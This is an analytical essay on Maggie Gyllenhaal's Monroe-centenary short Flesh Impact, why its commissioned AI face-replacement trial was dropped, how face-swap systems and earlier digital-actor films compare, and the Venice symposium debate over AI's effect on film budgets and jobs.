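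StreamingSwap runs at close to cinema's 24 frames per second on a single gaming graphics card, and it stayed stable in videos of up to ten minutes. But a film production can process a shot overnight, so speed matters much more to someone faking a live video call than it did to Gyllenhaal.

The likeness scores are only a rough guide. Luo and colleagues use the same face-recognition method, ArcFace, to train their model and to score it, so the model could score higher without its faces looking any more like the person to a human viewer. They also note that InSwapper scored high but produced less realistic faces in the examples they show. Scores also vary widely between tests. FaceAdapter's identity similarity is 0.129 in Luo and colleagues' table and 0.66 in Li and colleagues' test under normal conditions. The footage may explain some of the gap, since Li and colleagues filmed people sitting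 and talking in front of a phone, while Luo and colleagues used clips meant to resemble cinema.

Li and colleagues also warn that a program that returned the performer's own face unchanged would get perfect scores for pose and expression. A low expression error is therefore meaningful only if the face has actually changed.

### Training on licensed footage

A licence affects who can object to the result and limits how much material the model can learn from. The networks and loss functions are the same whoever owns the films.

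Moonvalley sells Marey, a video generator that it says it trained only on licensed data. *Reimagining the New Hollywood Studio*, Venice Production Bridge's notice for a panel that Moonvalley co-hosted, promotes Marey's controls for camera motion and "performance pose". Judging by its name, the second control lets a film-maker dictate how a figure moves. Controlling a body's pose is very different from controlling an expression as slight as a half-smile, and the notice includes no test results. It is also the company's own advertising, so it is weak evidence even for the claim about the training data. Moonvalley works with Asteria, an AI film studio that the producer Bryn Mooser founded with the actress Natasha Lyonne.

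It is hard to guarantee that a face-swapping system was "trained only on licensed films", because developers rarely build one from scratch. StreamingSwap began as a copy of DreamID-V, which was built on Wan, a large general video model. Its training pairs came from InSwapper, and Luo and colleagues note that nobody has publicly documented how InSwapper was trained. If a studio licensed every Monroe film and used them to adjust a system like this, its licences would cover only the last stage of training. For the claim to be true, the studio would also need licences for the general model and for any program that made the training pairs.

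A production could avoid this by training the classic encoder and decoders from scratch on licensed films alone, but the size of the archive would then matter. Monroe appeared in about thirty films, which come to fifty hours at a hundred minutes each. She is on screen for only part of that time, and many of her early roles were small. Luo and colleagues trained on a thousand hours of video. The comparison is a little unfair because their model had to work for any face, whereas a Monroe decoder only has to draw hers. Fifty hours also contain millions of frames.

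Variety is probably a bigger problem than quantity. Monroe's decoder is trained only on the expressions she made in the licensed films. If Johnson makes an expression that Monroe never made in them, the encoder will produce a code unlike any in the decoder's training. The decoder might then produce the nearest expression it was trained on, or a blurred one. *Some Like It Hot* is full of charm and comic surprise, but it would be a poor source for a woman looking back on an abusive career. *The Misfits* and *Don't Bother to Knock* have darker material, which the production could use if it could license them. *Some Like It Hot* and *The Misfits* are also in black and white, so they don't show the colour of Monroe's skin. Studio lighting and heavy make-up also hide some of the small movements that a modern camera would pick up on Johnson.

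This is an inference from the design, and the available measurements support it only indirectly. Li and colleagues tested 14 systems on ordinary clips and then on clips where the pose, expression or lighting differed between the two people. Identity similarity fell and pose error rose for all 14, while expression error hardly changed. They saw failures most often in parts of the face that change shape a lot, such as the mouth. But these systems work from pictures of a person they weren't trained on, so the test can't show how a decoder trained on 1950s films would behave.

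A system that uses an identity vector needs only one good photograph of Monroe, so the small archive is not a problem. However, it has to infer how her face moves from what it has learned about other people's faces. It might well produce a believable smile on a face shaped like Monroe's that differs from how she smiled.

A production working with a living actor can record any material it lacks. Scientific American describes a video-game actor who made faces inside an orb-shaped scanner, recorded his lines in a booth, and acted out many scenes separately so that the studio could capture his movements. Monroe died in 1962, so a production recreating her can't make new recordings of her and has to work from those that exist.

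### *Rogue One* and *Here*

Film-makers had released big productions with digital faces well before 2026. In *Rogue One*, the 2016 *Star Wars* film, the English actor Guy Henry plays Grand Moff Tarkin with the face of Peter Cushing, who first played the role in 1977 and died in 1994. At the end, the Norwegian actress Ingvild Deila appears for a few seconds with the face of the young Carrie Fisher.

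The effects company Industrial Light & Magic did this with computer graphics, and did not train a model on Cushing's films to do the swap. It built a digital head, recorded Henry's facial movements with helmet-mounted cameras, and transferred them to the head. Henry and Cushing moved their mouths differently when they spoke, so a faithful copy of Henry's performance looked less like Cushing, the same conflict as with the loss weights. The animators adjusted the performance by hand, and could decide for each shot and line how much of Henry to keep.

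Some critics admired Tarkin or at least accepted him, while others found his skin and mouth distracting and compared him to a video game character. Some people also objected to reviving a dead actor at all, although Cushing's estate had agreed. The film took more than a billion dollars and received an Oscar nomination for its visual effects. Its success shows that audiences will put up with an imperfect digital face in a supporting part, in a film they already want to see, but it is much weaker evidence that they liked the face.

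In *Here* (2024), directed by Robert Zemeckis, Tom Hanks and Robin Wright play a couple from their teens to old age. Metaphysic trained its models on pictures of the two actors when they were young and put those younger faces over their performances. The system was fast enough to show a rough version on a monitor during filming, so the actors and Zemeckis could adjust the acting to suit the younger faces.

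Making an actor look younger is much easier than turning Johnson into Monroe. The performer and the new face belong to the same person, so Hanks's way of smiling is already right for the young Hanks, and the system has to compromise less between keeping the performance and matching the face. The system could also learn from decades of both actors' films, and the actors could approve the results. The younger faces still didn't match the actors' bodies, and some viewers noticed teenagers who moved and sounded like people in late middle age.

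Most critics disliked *Here*, and it earned well under half of its reported budget of about $50 million. But many of the complaints were about the sentimental script and the camera, which stays in one spot for almost the whole film. Reviewers disagreed about the faces, and some thought they were the most successful part. So neither the failure of *Here* nor the success of *Rogue One*, with its digital Tarkin, shows whether the face replacement worked.

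### The generated Val Kilmer

The best-documented recent case is *As Deep as the Grave*, an independent historical drama about two archaeologists in the 1920s. Val Kilmer had agreed to play Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, but was too ill to film and died in 2025. The director, Coerte Voorhees, and his brother John, the producer, then used generative AI to put him in the film.

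The film featuring an AI-generated Val Kilmer isn't out yet. The production company expects to release it in 2027, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). By early December 2026, the public had seen a trailer from April and a new clip of about three minutes.

It is less clear whose performance is under the face. Good Morning America's *Val Kilmer returns to the big screen with the help of AI* (2026) reports that the film-makers worked from archive material, family photographs and voice recordings. The A.V. Club's *An AI-recreated "Val Kilmer" will appear in film* adds, citing Variety, that they planned to use pictures and footage from his younger and later years. Kilmer never filmed the part, and the brothers don't mention a stand-in in these reports. If there was none, this is video generation and not face replacement, and there was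 no actor's expression to preserve. Somebody would still have decided what the face should do, but by directing a model.

Kilmer's estate approved the project, received payment and supplied material. Some reports say that Kilmer himself also approved, and John Voorhees says Kilmer gave his "blessing" for the character. However, Coerte Voorhees told ABC News that when Kilmer died, the film-makers weren't planning to use AI and had instead cut a large part of the story. It seems clear that Kilmer wanted the role, but the evidence that he agreed to be recreated with AI is weaker.

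The new clip is a demanding test because Kilmer's character appears half-naked in full daylight, fights, speaks, and has several close-ups. Outlaw (2026), in *Full Scene of AI-Generated Val Kilmer Called "Impressive" By Some*, found none of the usual giveaways, such as extra fingers, and thought the figure looked coherent. Some people online said they wouldn't have known the difference if nobody had told them. Another commenter called it impressive but found the acting "just empty and soulless". The A.V. Club's *Cinematic necromancers say AI Val Kilmer could be "an Avatar moment"* (2026) called the result a "hollow mimic" of a beloved actor, and its headline mocked Coerte Voorhees's prediction that the film will matter as *Avatar* and *Star Wars* did.

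Even some of the people who disliked the clip accepted that it looked real and complained about the acting instead. Critics of Tarkin in 2016 often did not accept that he looked real. But the reactions to the clip are only a handful of social media comments, too few to show what viewers in general thought, and everyone who commented knew beforehand that they were looking at AI.

The film-makers also chose which scene to release, presumably a good one. In April they said that Kilmer would be on screen for more than an hour, and nobody yet knows whether an audience will accept a generated actor for that long. His screen time may change, because Coerte Voorhees is still cutting the film down from a reported four and a half hours.

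## From a car advertisement to a discarded AI version: the making of Flesh Impact

*As Deep as the Grave* used AI because the actor its makers wanted had died. The Monroe project began as an advertisement for a Genesis car, and AI was part of it before there was a script or a director.

### The doors of the GV90 and Innocean's clip

The GV90 in *Flesh Impact* is the top version, and Genesis plans to build only 222 of them. It has no pillar between the front and back doors, so opening both leaves the whole side of the car unobstructed. In *단 222대…뉴욕 제네시스 하우스에서 만난 'GV90 네오룬 퍼스트 에디션'*, the Korean journalist 최 (2026) described one on display in New York and reported Genesis's claim that no earlier car had doors of this kind that open independently of each other.

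Amy Marentic, the chief marketing officer of Genesis Motor America, told Marketing Brew that the unusual way of getting in and out of the car led her team to brainstorm about iconic arrivals. She recalled them asking a version of the ideal dinner guest question: "If anybody could get out of this vehicle, who would it be?"

The advertising agency Innocean then made an AI video of Monroe stepping out of the car, which showed the client the idea as a drawing might once have done. "We all got goosebumps," Marentic said, and the team began to discuss it seriously. Innocean already made ordinary commercials for Genesis, including one in which a child pulls a rainbow out of the sky and fixes it to an SUV, according to Indie Agency News' *INNOCEAN USA Pulls Rainbows from the Sky for Genesis*.

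Genesis doesn't seem to have released the clip. Marentic did not say which software Innocean used or whether an actress performed the movement, so the clip could have been made with video generation or face replacement.

According to Marketing Brew, Genesis contacted Authentic Brands Group only after settling on Monroe, so Innocean had made its AI Monroe before the estate agreed to anything. That hardly matters for a video that a few people watched in a meeting, but Gyllenhaal's later assurance about licensed films covered only the trial on her own film, and nobody has given the same assurance about Innocean's clip.

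The centenary was also a late addition to the plan. Genesis asked Authentic whether a Monroe project was feasible, and learned that it could coincide with celebrations of her 100th birthday. Authentic approved, and Genesis then worked out what to make. By the July press release, Genesis was presenting the film as "created in honor of Marilyn Monroe's centennial".

Marentic told Marketing Brew that she did not want people to see the film as a way of using Monroe to sell a car. She described it as a birthday gift, the serious role that Monroe had always wanted. This is a little hard to reconcile with her account of the brainstorm, which was about how to sell a vehicle. But the company left most of the selling to a separate campaign, with a television commercial and digital advertising, while the film played at festivals before an online release. Zach Blume, co-founder of the creative agency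 Portal A, called this approach "very rare, but not unheard of", because few brands are patient enough to wait for a festival run to end.

The brainstorm's theme lasted until the launch. When Genesis showed the car in San Francisco on 19 August, it titled the announcement *A NEW ICON'S ARRIVAL* (Genesis Motor America, 2026).

### Hiring Gyllenhaal

Genesis wanted a woman to direct the film and quickly chose Gyllenhaal, partly because she was an experienced actress. Neither side has said when Genesis approached her, but Tracy reported that she told the audience in Busan she had considered the idea while editing *The Bride!*, which came out in March 2026. Genesis must have approached her before then, and by 28 July it was releasing pictures from the finished shoot.

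Gyllenhaal has given three accounts of her interest in Monroe. The press release quotes her as saying she had "always been fascinated" by Monroe. In her statement for La Biennale di Venezia, she wrote that she "didn't know much about her" when the request came, though Monroe's performances had mesmerised her. She told A Rabbit's Foot that she "really wasn't particularly interested in her", apart from the sadness and humour she saw coming through the act. The interview is probably the most reliable, because a director has little reason to play down her enthusiasm for a sponsor's subject, while quotations in press releases are meant to promote something.

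The film began as a commission rather than a passion project, and Gyllenhaal wasn't sure that she had anything to say. She asked for a weekend to daydream about Monroe at 100, according to WorldPing's *How Maggie Gyllenhaal Used Dakota Johnson and Ellen Burstyn*, a brief summary of a Variety interview. Once she had the idea, she finished the script in a week. By Tracy's account, about 95% of it reached the screen. Dropping the AI probably didn't force much rewriting, since it would have changed only how the younger Monroe looked.

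Marentic said that Genesis had shared some ideas, but that the script, the concept of the finished film and the idea of casting Burstyn were Gyllenhaal's alone. Burstyn was a good fit because she had met Monroe and owned Monroe's annotated copy of *The Thinking Body*, a book about posture and movement. Between takes, she told the crew stories about Monroe.

Innocean's original image survived in an altered form. In the finished film, a Monroe still arrives in a GV90, but she is 100 years old and played by a 93-year-old actress. The image that gave the marketing team goosebumps was presumably of a younger Monroe.

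### Why Gyllenhaal hesitated over Johnson

Gyllenhaal thought of Johnson from the start of the writing but kept pushing the idea away because she "didn't think she looked like Marilyn". The worry was reasonable, since viewers know the young Monroe's face so well.

Gyllenhaal changed her mind by thinking back to *The Lost Daughter*, in which Jessie Buckley and Olivia Colman play the same woman at different ages. They don't look alike, and viewers just have to accept that they are one person. Gyllenhaal decided that viewers could do the same for *Flesh Impact*, and that Johnson's skill mattered more than her face.

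The AI trial seems odd here because it was meant to supply the resemblance to Monroe that Gyllenhaal says she had decided she didn't need. She hasn't said whether the commissioners asked for AI before or after she cast Johnson. If they asked before, the prospect of adding Monroe's face later might have made it easier to choose an actress who didn't look like her. If they asked afterwards, they may have had the same worry about resemblance that Gyllenhaal had just overcome.

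Hindsight may also have shaped Gyllenhaal's explanation of the casting. She gave it in September and October, when she already knew that the AI had failed and that the film would have to work with Johnson's own face. During casting, she may have been less sure that resemblance didn't matter.

### The trial, step by step

Gyllenhaal told A Rabbit's Foot that she was asked to consider a version of the film in which Monroe "could look exactly like she had looked in her 30s". She was doubtful but curious, and remembered thinking, "This really sounds like magic."

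The production licensed some of Monroe's films, and the people running the AI began training a model on them to produce her face. The plan was to lay that face over Johnson's in the flashbacks. Gyllenhaal looked at the results, preferred Johnson without them, and dropped the AI version.

It isn't entirely clear how much of this the team completed. In the interview, Gyllenhaal spoke of people who "started trying to train" a face that "could essentially have gone over Dakota's", which might describe a project that stopped before anyone had a usable shot. She sounded more definite at the symposium, where The A.V. Club quotes her as saying that the reasons for making the film "were killed off in the AI version". It would be strange to say this about something she had never seen. The team probably put Monroe's face on at least a few test shots of Johnson, but nothing suggests that they ever had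 a complete cut of the film with the new face.

Someone must also have filmed Johnson in the role by then, perhaps in a camera test or during the shoot itself, because Gyllenhaal was comparing the AI with what she could see in Johnson's eyes. The trial took place before 4 September, when Gyllenhaal spoke about it in the past tense, and quite possibly before the July press release, which doesn't mention AI.

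The commissioners may have expected the trial to work because they had already seen an AI Monroe in Innocean's clip and loved her. But the woman in the clip only had to get out of a car, look like Monroe and move well for a few seconds, while Gyllenhaal needed a character who could remember an unhappy marriage. This explanation is a guess, since neither Gyllenhaal nor Marentic has linked the clip to the request.

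### "Real people" and other conflicts

Marentic spoke to Marketing Brew between the 28 July press release and the car's unveiling on 19 August. She said making the film with real people was important to the brand, and the article mentions AI only in connection with the brainstorm. A reader would have concluded that AI played no part in the film after that. A few weeks later, Gyllenhaal said that "the people who commissioned this project" had asked her to use AI.

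Both women could technically be right. Even the AI version used a real actress under Monroe's face, and if Gyllenhaal had already dropped that version, Marentic was accurately describing the film as it then stood. Marentic also may not have made the request herself. The A.V. Club took the commissioners to be Genesis Motor America, but Gyllenhaal's phrase could also include Innocean, which co-produced the film and had made the clip.

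Still, Marentic was explaining how AI had helped the project, so a trial on the film itself would have been an obvious thing to mention. Perhaps she didn't know about it. More likely, as a marketing chief launching a car, she saw no reason to bring up a failed experiment. Her statement is good evidence of how Genesis wanted people to see the film in August, but weak evidence that the company had always wanted to make it without AI.

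Gyllenhaal hasn't said how long the attempt lasted, and her comments give different impressions. She told the symposium, "We worked hard at it," but told A Rabbit's Foot that she saw the problem "pretty much immediately". Both could be true if she disliked the first results and the team then spent weeks trying to improve them. Both could also be true if the attempt took only a few days, since training a model and preparing the footage is hard work even when the result is disappointing. The length matters because a long effort by skilled people would be stronger evidence against the technology than a quick look at early tests.

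The sources also disagree on a smaller point, who ended the trial. TechRadar quotes Gyllenhaal as saying "they threw it away", which would mean that the commissioners gave up. CP24, Screen Daily and The A.V. Club, which took its quotation from Variety, all have "I threw it away". TechRadar's version also breaks off in the middle of her next sentence, before she says what the AI version had killed off, so it looks like the less careful transcript. "I" is almost certainly correct. The clients therefore asked for AI, paid for the film, and still let the director decide against it, though nobody has said how they reacted.

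TechRadar's headline says Gyllenhaal was "pressured" to use the technology, and The A.V. Club describes Genesis as "prodding" her. In every quotation, she says the commissioners "asked" her, or asked her to consider it, and at the symposium she added, "I went for it." A request from whoever is paying is harder to refuse than most, and she had reason to be polite about a sponsor three days before the premiere. But if the commissioners had insisted, it would be difficult to explain why Johnson has her own face in the finished film.

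### Details that nobody has made public

Gyllenhaal hasn't named the supplier, and her phrase "licensable AI" could describe products from several companies.

She hasn't listed the films that the production licensed for training either. When A Rabbit's Foot asked what she had watched to prepare, she named *Bus Stop*, which surprised her, and *The Misfits*. She didn't say that these films were used for training.

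The number of shots in the trial is also unknown, but it was probably small, because Johnson appears only in brief flashes in a film of about 17 minutes. No one has given the cost of the licences, the AI work or the whole film. The AI could hardly have saved much money, since the production still had to film Johnson.

It is less clear whether any AI remains in the finished visual effects. Gyllenhaal's statement that she threw the AI version away is good evidence that Monroe's copied face is gone, but she wasn't asked about smaller uses, such as cleaning up a background. La Biennale's credits don't name an AI company, which proves little because a supplier whose work was discarded might not be credited. Tara DeMarco, who has the effects credit, spent more than twelve years at the effects company The Mill, where she worked on Super Bowl commercials, and later supervised the effects on Marvel's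 series *WandaVision*, according to The Art of VFX's *WandaVision*. She would have been well qualified to oversee a face replacement, but her credit alone isn't evidence of one.

Neither Genesis nor Innocean seems to have responded publicly to her account by early December 2026. The symposium reports include no comment from either company, so Gyllenhaal is the only person involved who has described the trial. She kept promoting the film with Genesis afterwards. The film had its Asian premiere in Busan on 8 October, and Tracy's report of the Q&A there covers the commission, the script and the casting, but not the AI.

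## What "fundamentally did not work" meant

Nobody outside the production has seen the AI version, so the only evidence of why it failed is a few sentences from the symposium and one long interview answer. "It fundamentally did not work" could mean that the picture looked bad. It could also mean that the picture looked fine but weakened Johnson's acting, or that the tool reproduced Monroe's face well but the face was wrong for this film. Better software would fix a bad picture and might fix the problem with the acting, but it wouldn't help if Gyllenhaal didn't want Monroe's face there at all.

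### The reasons Gyllenhaal gave

At the symposium, Gyllenhaal mainly compared the AI version with Johnson's performance. Screen Daily quoted her as saying that what came through in Johnson's performance was "so much more moving, human and alive". She didn't list any faults in the AI version.

Gyllenhaal explained herself more fully to A Rabbit's Foot. She sees the famous Monroe as an act, and she was less interested in the act than in the "sadness, real humour, pleasure" that showed through it. She wanted her film to get past the act and imagine Monroe's inner life, and for that, she said, "I couldn't put a machine over her face."

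Copying Monroe's face doesn't automatically bring back her act. If Johnson looks frightened, a good system makes Monroe's face look frightened too, even if the model learned that face from comedies.

The AI version could still get in the way. The software might lose the small movements that made Johnson's fear believable. Or it might keep them all, but viewers might still think of Monroe the icon because they have seen that exact face on so many posters. Gyllenhaal's explanation fits both possibilities.

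Monroe's films were probably not the obstacle. According to Tracy, Gyllenhaal said in Busan that she had found "a really wide spectrum of feelings, even in her really silly, adorable comedies". If she is right, a model trained on Monroe's films had a wide range of emotion to learn from, as well as glamour.

The commissioners wanted a Monroe who looked exactly as she had in her thirties, but Gyllenhaal told A Rabbit's Foot that she and her actresses were attempting "the opposite of an imitation". So the trial could have given the commissioners what they asked for and still have failed by her standard.

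Some of her other objections to AI have less to do with the trial. She told the symposium that she finds the life in a film by working with her actors, cinematographer, production designer and gaffer (the head of lighting). She gave the example of Jessie Buckley, the star of *The Bride!*, whose brilliance she attributed to "her bouncing off the world" and thought impossible to replicate. A month later, she told reporters in Busan that a film drawing on her whole crew's ideas would be "exponentially better" than one she imagined alone in her room, according to IANS's *Maggie Gyllenhaal criticises directors who suppress collaborators, aren’t open to ideas* (2026).

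That is a good argument against a director working alone and typing descriptions into a video generator, but it explains much less about *Flesh Impact*, because Johnson acted with a director and a crew. The A.V. Club adds that Gyllenhaal cited environmental concerns as a reason she isn't eager to try AI again. Those concerns may be a good reason to avoid the technology, but they can't explain why she found the shots disappointing.

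### Was the picture bad?

The simplest explanation is that Monroe's face looked wrong. The mouth might have shifted out of place, or the skin might have looked waxy. Visible flaws in the first tests would also explain how Gyllenhaal could see the problem almost at once and the team could still work hard on it.

People also use the words "human" and "alive" when a digital face lacks something they can't name. An effects artist who worked on Dior's digital Monroe similarly complained that the result lacked a bit of life. A director without much interest in software might well describe a technical fault this way.

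However, she never mentioned a visible fault. People who dislike a digital face usually complain about its eyes, mouth or skin, as critics did with Tarkin in *Rogue One*, and a symposium audience worried about AI would have welcomed a story about a monstrous Marilyn. She may have kept quiet about such a fault out of politeness towards her sponsor.

The A.V. Club's article describes AI as producing "an uncanny mimic lacquered over a human face". This is the writer's opinion of the technology in general, though it is easy to misread as a description of the discarded shots. Nothing suggests that the writer had seen any of the footage.

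### Did it weaken Johnson's acting?

This explanation fits her words best. She spoke about what was "coming through" Johnson, and told A Rabbit's Foot, "I was seeing in her eyes an imagined human being." She valued the project for Johnson's performance, so a tool that lost a little of it could ruin a shot that looked good to everyone else.

It is also technically plausible, since developers often have to give up some of the performer's expression to get a closer likeness. Researchers measure that loss numerically, but nobody has shown how large it has to be before viewers stop caring about a character.

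In one respect Gyllenhaal was well placed to judge. If she watched the same takes with and without Monroe's face, the acting, lighting and script were the same in both. That is a much cleaner comparison than critics can make between, say, *Here* and another film about a marriage.

But Gyllenhaal was a single viewer who knew which version was which. She had chosen Johnson for her skill, and she admitted to A Rabbit's Foot that she "never really thought it was going to work". She had presumably watched Johnson's own face for hours before she saw the replacement, and anyone might find the familiar version more alive under those conditions. Her preference is therefore weaker evidence about how an audience would have reacted. She may still have been right, and a director's job is largely to make such judgements without a controlled test.

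### Did the tool suit a different film?

Gyllenhaal told A Rabbit's Foot that the tool was stopping "the very thing I was trying to do". She was objecting to its effect on the film's purpose as much as to the quality of the result, so perhaps the software made a convincing Monroe that she had no use for.

Some of what Gyllenhaal said in Busan supports this. *Maggie Gyllenhaal imagines Marilyn Monroe at 100* (Moon, 2026) reports that she doubted Genesis had imagined Monroe would actually be 100 in the film, and that she pitched the idea expecting the company to refuse. Genesis may well have had in mind a tribute centred on the young, glamorous Monroe. A perfect copy of her face would have suited that, as it suited Innocean's clip of her getting out of the car, but it was much less useful in a film about an old woman who has had enough of being looked at.

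Gyllenhaal also said, in Tracy's report, that the aim was to let Monroe act in a way she "maybe wasn't totally given" the chance to when she was alive. "I needed a great actress in order to do that," Gyllenhaal said. A digital replica could supply only Monroe's face, so someone else would have had to do the acting.

In the same interview with A Rabbit's Foot, Gyllenhaal also said, "If it had worked, I would have been in an ethical bind," which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If covering Johnson's face defeated the purpose of the film however well the software did it, the AI version could never have worked, and she would have faced no bind. Her remark suggests she could imagine a version good enough to tempt her.

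So the most likely account combines the last two explanations. The software hid some of Johnson's performance, and Gyllenhaal minded more than most directors would have because the film depended on that performance. A director making a perfume commercial might have been delighted with the same shots. The picture may also have been poor, but her words support that explanation less.

### The "ethical bind"

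Gyllenhaal didn't tell A Rabbit's Foot what the bind would have been. The best clue is how she talked about Monroe in Busan. She said she related to how Monroe "was consumed" and thought every actress experiences a little of the same. According to 이 (2026), in *BIFF #2호 [화보] 영화, 이야기 장으로 펼쳐지다*, she agreed with Billy Wilder that Monroe's presence on screen makes people want to touch her, and felt the urge herself. She then asked what the person being touched suffers as a result.

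It would have been awkward to ask that question in a film that used Monroe's face in a new performance without her consent. There may have been other worries. Audiences would have seen Johnson's performance under another woman's face, and Gyllenhaal would have been helping to prove the value of a technology she expected to put her colleagues out of work.

Dropping the AI removed only part of the problem. The finished film still uses Monroe's name and her unhappy life to promote a car, and she couldn't agree to that either. A critic could reasonably argue that a copied face is just a more obvious form of the same thing. But actors have always played dead people, and audiences know they are watching an actor's interpretation, which a replica makes easier to forget.

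The remark also affects how much weight her verdict deserves. She tried AI rather than refusing it on principle, and its failure saved her from having to decide. Having tried it makes her more credible than someone who condemned the technology without looking at it. But she also had a reason to be relieved when it failed, and people who hope for a result tend to see it sooner.

### What the trial says about AI video

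CP24 reported that Gyllenhaal's statement "underlines the current limitations of AI video technology". That follows only if the software caused the failure and was typical of what was available in 2026. There is some evidence that the software caused the failure, but almost none that it was typical.

The production ran a single trial with software that nobody has named. Another supplier might have done better or worse, since the seven systems that Luo and colleagues tested on the same clips differed enormously. The trial also involved only face replacement, so its result can't be generalized to every other use of AI video.

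The trial shows only that a 2026 production with a sponsor's money, licensed films and an experienced effects supervisor tried to put a famous face over a good performance, and the director preferred the performance alone. A company that claims its software can do this without losing anything should have to explain such a case. The case doesn't show how often directors reach the same conclusion, since those who are happy with the result have less reason to announce it, and many of those who aren't probably say nothing either.

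Some panellists at the symposium went further and said that audiences would be able to distinguish films made by people from content made by AI, according to Screen Daily. Gyllenhaal's experience is not evidence for this, because she already knew which shots were made with AI.

### How an experiment could separate the picture from the label

A person who knows that a face is AI-generated may find it emptier for that reason alone. The commenter who called the generated Val Kilmer "empty and soulless" also knew that the clip was AI-generated. An experiment could measure the effect of knowing this separately from any damage the software does to the acting.

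Researchers would make two versions of several of Johnson's scenes, one with her own face and one with Monroe's. They would tell half the viewers of each version that AI had made the face, and the other half that they were watching an actress in make-up. Each viewer would see only one version and rate how moving it was from 1 to 7. Afterwards, the researchers would have to tell the misled viewers the truth. Suppose the average ratings came out like this (the numbers are invented).

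| Face on screen | Viewers told "make-up" | Viewers told "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson's own | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Monroe's | 4.8 | 4.0 |

Changing the face lowers the rating by 0.4 whatever viewers believe, and telling them the face is AI lowers it by 0.8 whichever face they see. Gyllenhaal compared Johnson's face, which she knew was real, with Monroe's, which she knew was AI. The table gives ratings of 5.2 and 4.0 for those two cases, and the picture accounts for only a third of the 1.2 difference. With other numbers, the picture could account for nearly all of it.

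The researchers could also ask viewers whether they were thinking about the character or about Marilyn Monroe, and whether the expressions looked genuine. If the expressions seemed just as genuine with Monroe's face but viewers kept thinking about her, that would support the idea that the tool suited a different film. If the expressions seemed less genuine, the software had probably weakened the acting.

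Monroe would be a difficult subject for the test. Most adults know she is dead, so many would guess that the face was AI whatever the researchers told them. Researchers could avoid this by using an unknown actress's face, but then they couldn't test what happens when viewers recognise an icon, so they would probably have to test both faces.

### Johnson without the digital face

If viewers needed Monroe's exact face to accept Johnson in the role, some critics should have complained that the finished film lacked it.

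The Upcoming's reviewer wrote that Gyllenhaal deliberately concentrates on Burstyn "instead of lingering on Johnson's youthful interpretation". She seemed to approve, because she saw the film as a rebellion against Hollywood's dislike of ageing. Cineccentric's reviewer gave the film three stars and was less enthusiastic about Johnson, who "does a good job but never comes close to Burstyn". This criticises Johnson's acting, not her looks. The same reviewer said that Burstyn embodies Monroe "despite all physical differences", so a lack of resemblance clearly didn't bother her much.

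Pond (2026), in *‘Flesh Impact’ Review*, called the film the biggest short to come out of Venice since Wes Anderson's *The Wonderful Story of Henry Sugar* in 2023, at least for "star power and cinematic oomph". The summary above the review wrongly names Dakota Fanning as the younger Monroe. Pond gives the length as 21 minutes, close to the 22 on the festival's credits page, which makes the longer running time more plausible despite the many reports of 17 minutes.

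None of these critics treated Johnson's lack of resemblance to Monroe as a weakness. Moon, who covered the Busan press conference, mentioned her "limited resemblance" only as background to Gyllenhaal's explanation.

The reviews modestly support Gyllenhaal's decision, since Johnson's own face did the film no obvious harm. But there are only a few reviews, and Johnson is on screen so briefly that a critic could easily overlook a poor likeness. The critics also couldn't compare her with the AI version. They mostly praised Burstyn, whose scenes would probably have been the same either way. Cineccentric's verdict is a little awkward for Gyllenhaal, who had said that the value lay in what Johnson was doing.

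The public began reacting before the premiere, when Genesis released the first photographs in July. Soap Central collected responses to Johnson's appearance under a headline about letting Monroe rest in peace. That is an objection to making the film at all, and a perfect digital Monroe would surely have strengthened the objection.

The Busan festival put *Flesh Impact* in the same section as Monroe's 1956 film *Bus Stop*, so anyone who saw both could compare Johnson with Monroe herself. Gyllenhaal seems to have been comfortable with that. She told reporters she wanted to know who Monroe was on the inside, and in Tracy's report she explained why she wants to see her actresses as themselves. She would rather watch an actor take on a role that forces them to learn something about themselves than watch Johnson or Burstyn repeat what they have "done a million times". It would be hard to see that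 happen to Johnson if Monroe's face covered hers.

These reports from Busan don't mention the AI trial, so Gyllenhaal's fullest explanation of it is still the one she gave A Rabbit's Foot. Genesis planned to put the film online after its festival run but doesn't seem to have done so by early December 2026. Most people with an opinion about Johnson's Monroe have therefore formed it from photographs, which show how closely she resembles Monroe but very little of how she acts.

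## The Venice argument over film budgets, jobs and actors' likenesses

Despite the failed trial, Gyllenhaal told the symposium that AI threatened the jobs of actors and crews even if it only ever made adequate films. Her argument depends on how cheap films can get, and the savings people had promised her are much larger than any that film-makers have shown so far.

### The speakers and their disagreements

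Alberto Barbera, the festival's artistic director, opened the symposium. Three days earlier, he had stressed AI's creative potential while acknowledging its dangers in an interview with the news agency AFP, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Venice Film Festival Head Stresses AI Potential* (2026). The festival was about to premiere a documentary made entirely with AI.

CAA, one of the two hosts, represents actors and directors, so it had a stake in their fees. The speakers included the directors Giuseppe Tornatore and Shannon Murphy, the Italian producer Lorenzo Mieli, the artist Marc Quinn, and Darren Walker, the chief executive of the production company Anonymous Content. Screen Daily's list of speakers, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from a company that makes AI video software.

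Many of the speakers saw benefits from AI in other fields, such as medical research. Some also thought it would help young film-makers without money or access to traditional equipment. Quinn doubted that AI could replace creativity, which he sees as communication between people. Walker pointed out that young people were returning to cinemas and live events, though this doesn't show that they would refuse to watch a film made with AI.

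Several speakers were more concerned about who owns AI, since a handful of companies dominate it. Clooney said he worried far more about what AI could do to people looking for information than about its effect on films.

### Gyllenhaal's economic argument

Gyllenhaal had heard that a $40 million film would soon cost $4 million with AI, and perhaps eventually $40,000. She accepted that this could open film-making to people who can't get into it now. But if a film that cheap is good enough to sell, she asked, "who's gonna give you $10 million to do it the old way?" The A.V. Club quoted her answer as "Nobody", apart from perhaps a tiny market.

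Her experience on *Flesh Impact* doesn't contradict this. The AI version failed by her standard, but a financier who wants a return may accept a lower one. She told the symposium that someone could probably make an "ok movie" efficiently at some point, and her argument doesn't depend on AI films being better than that.

Suppose a financier is choosing between a $4 million AI film and a $10 million film with actors and a crew. If she cares about total profit, the $10 million film has to earn $6 million more to match the AI film. If she has little money and cares about the return on each dollar, the $10 million film has to earn two and a half times as much. To match the return on a $40,000 film, it would have to earn 250 times as much.

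However, this leaves out marketing. Suppose each film also needs $10 million of advertising before many people will see it. That brings the totals to $14 million and $20 million, so the film with a crew needs to earn only about 43% more to give the same return. Even compared with the $40,000 film, it needs to earn about twice as much, not 250 times as much. A famous actress might bring in that much extra, so "nobody" is probably too strong.

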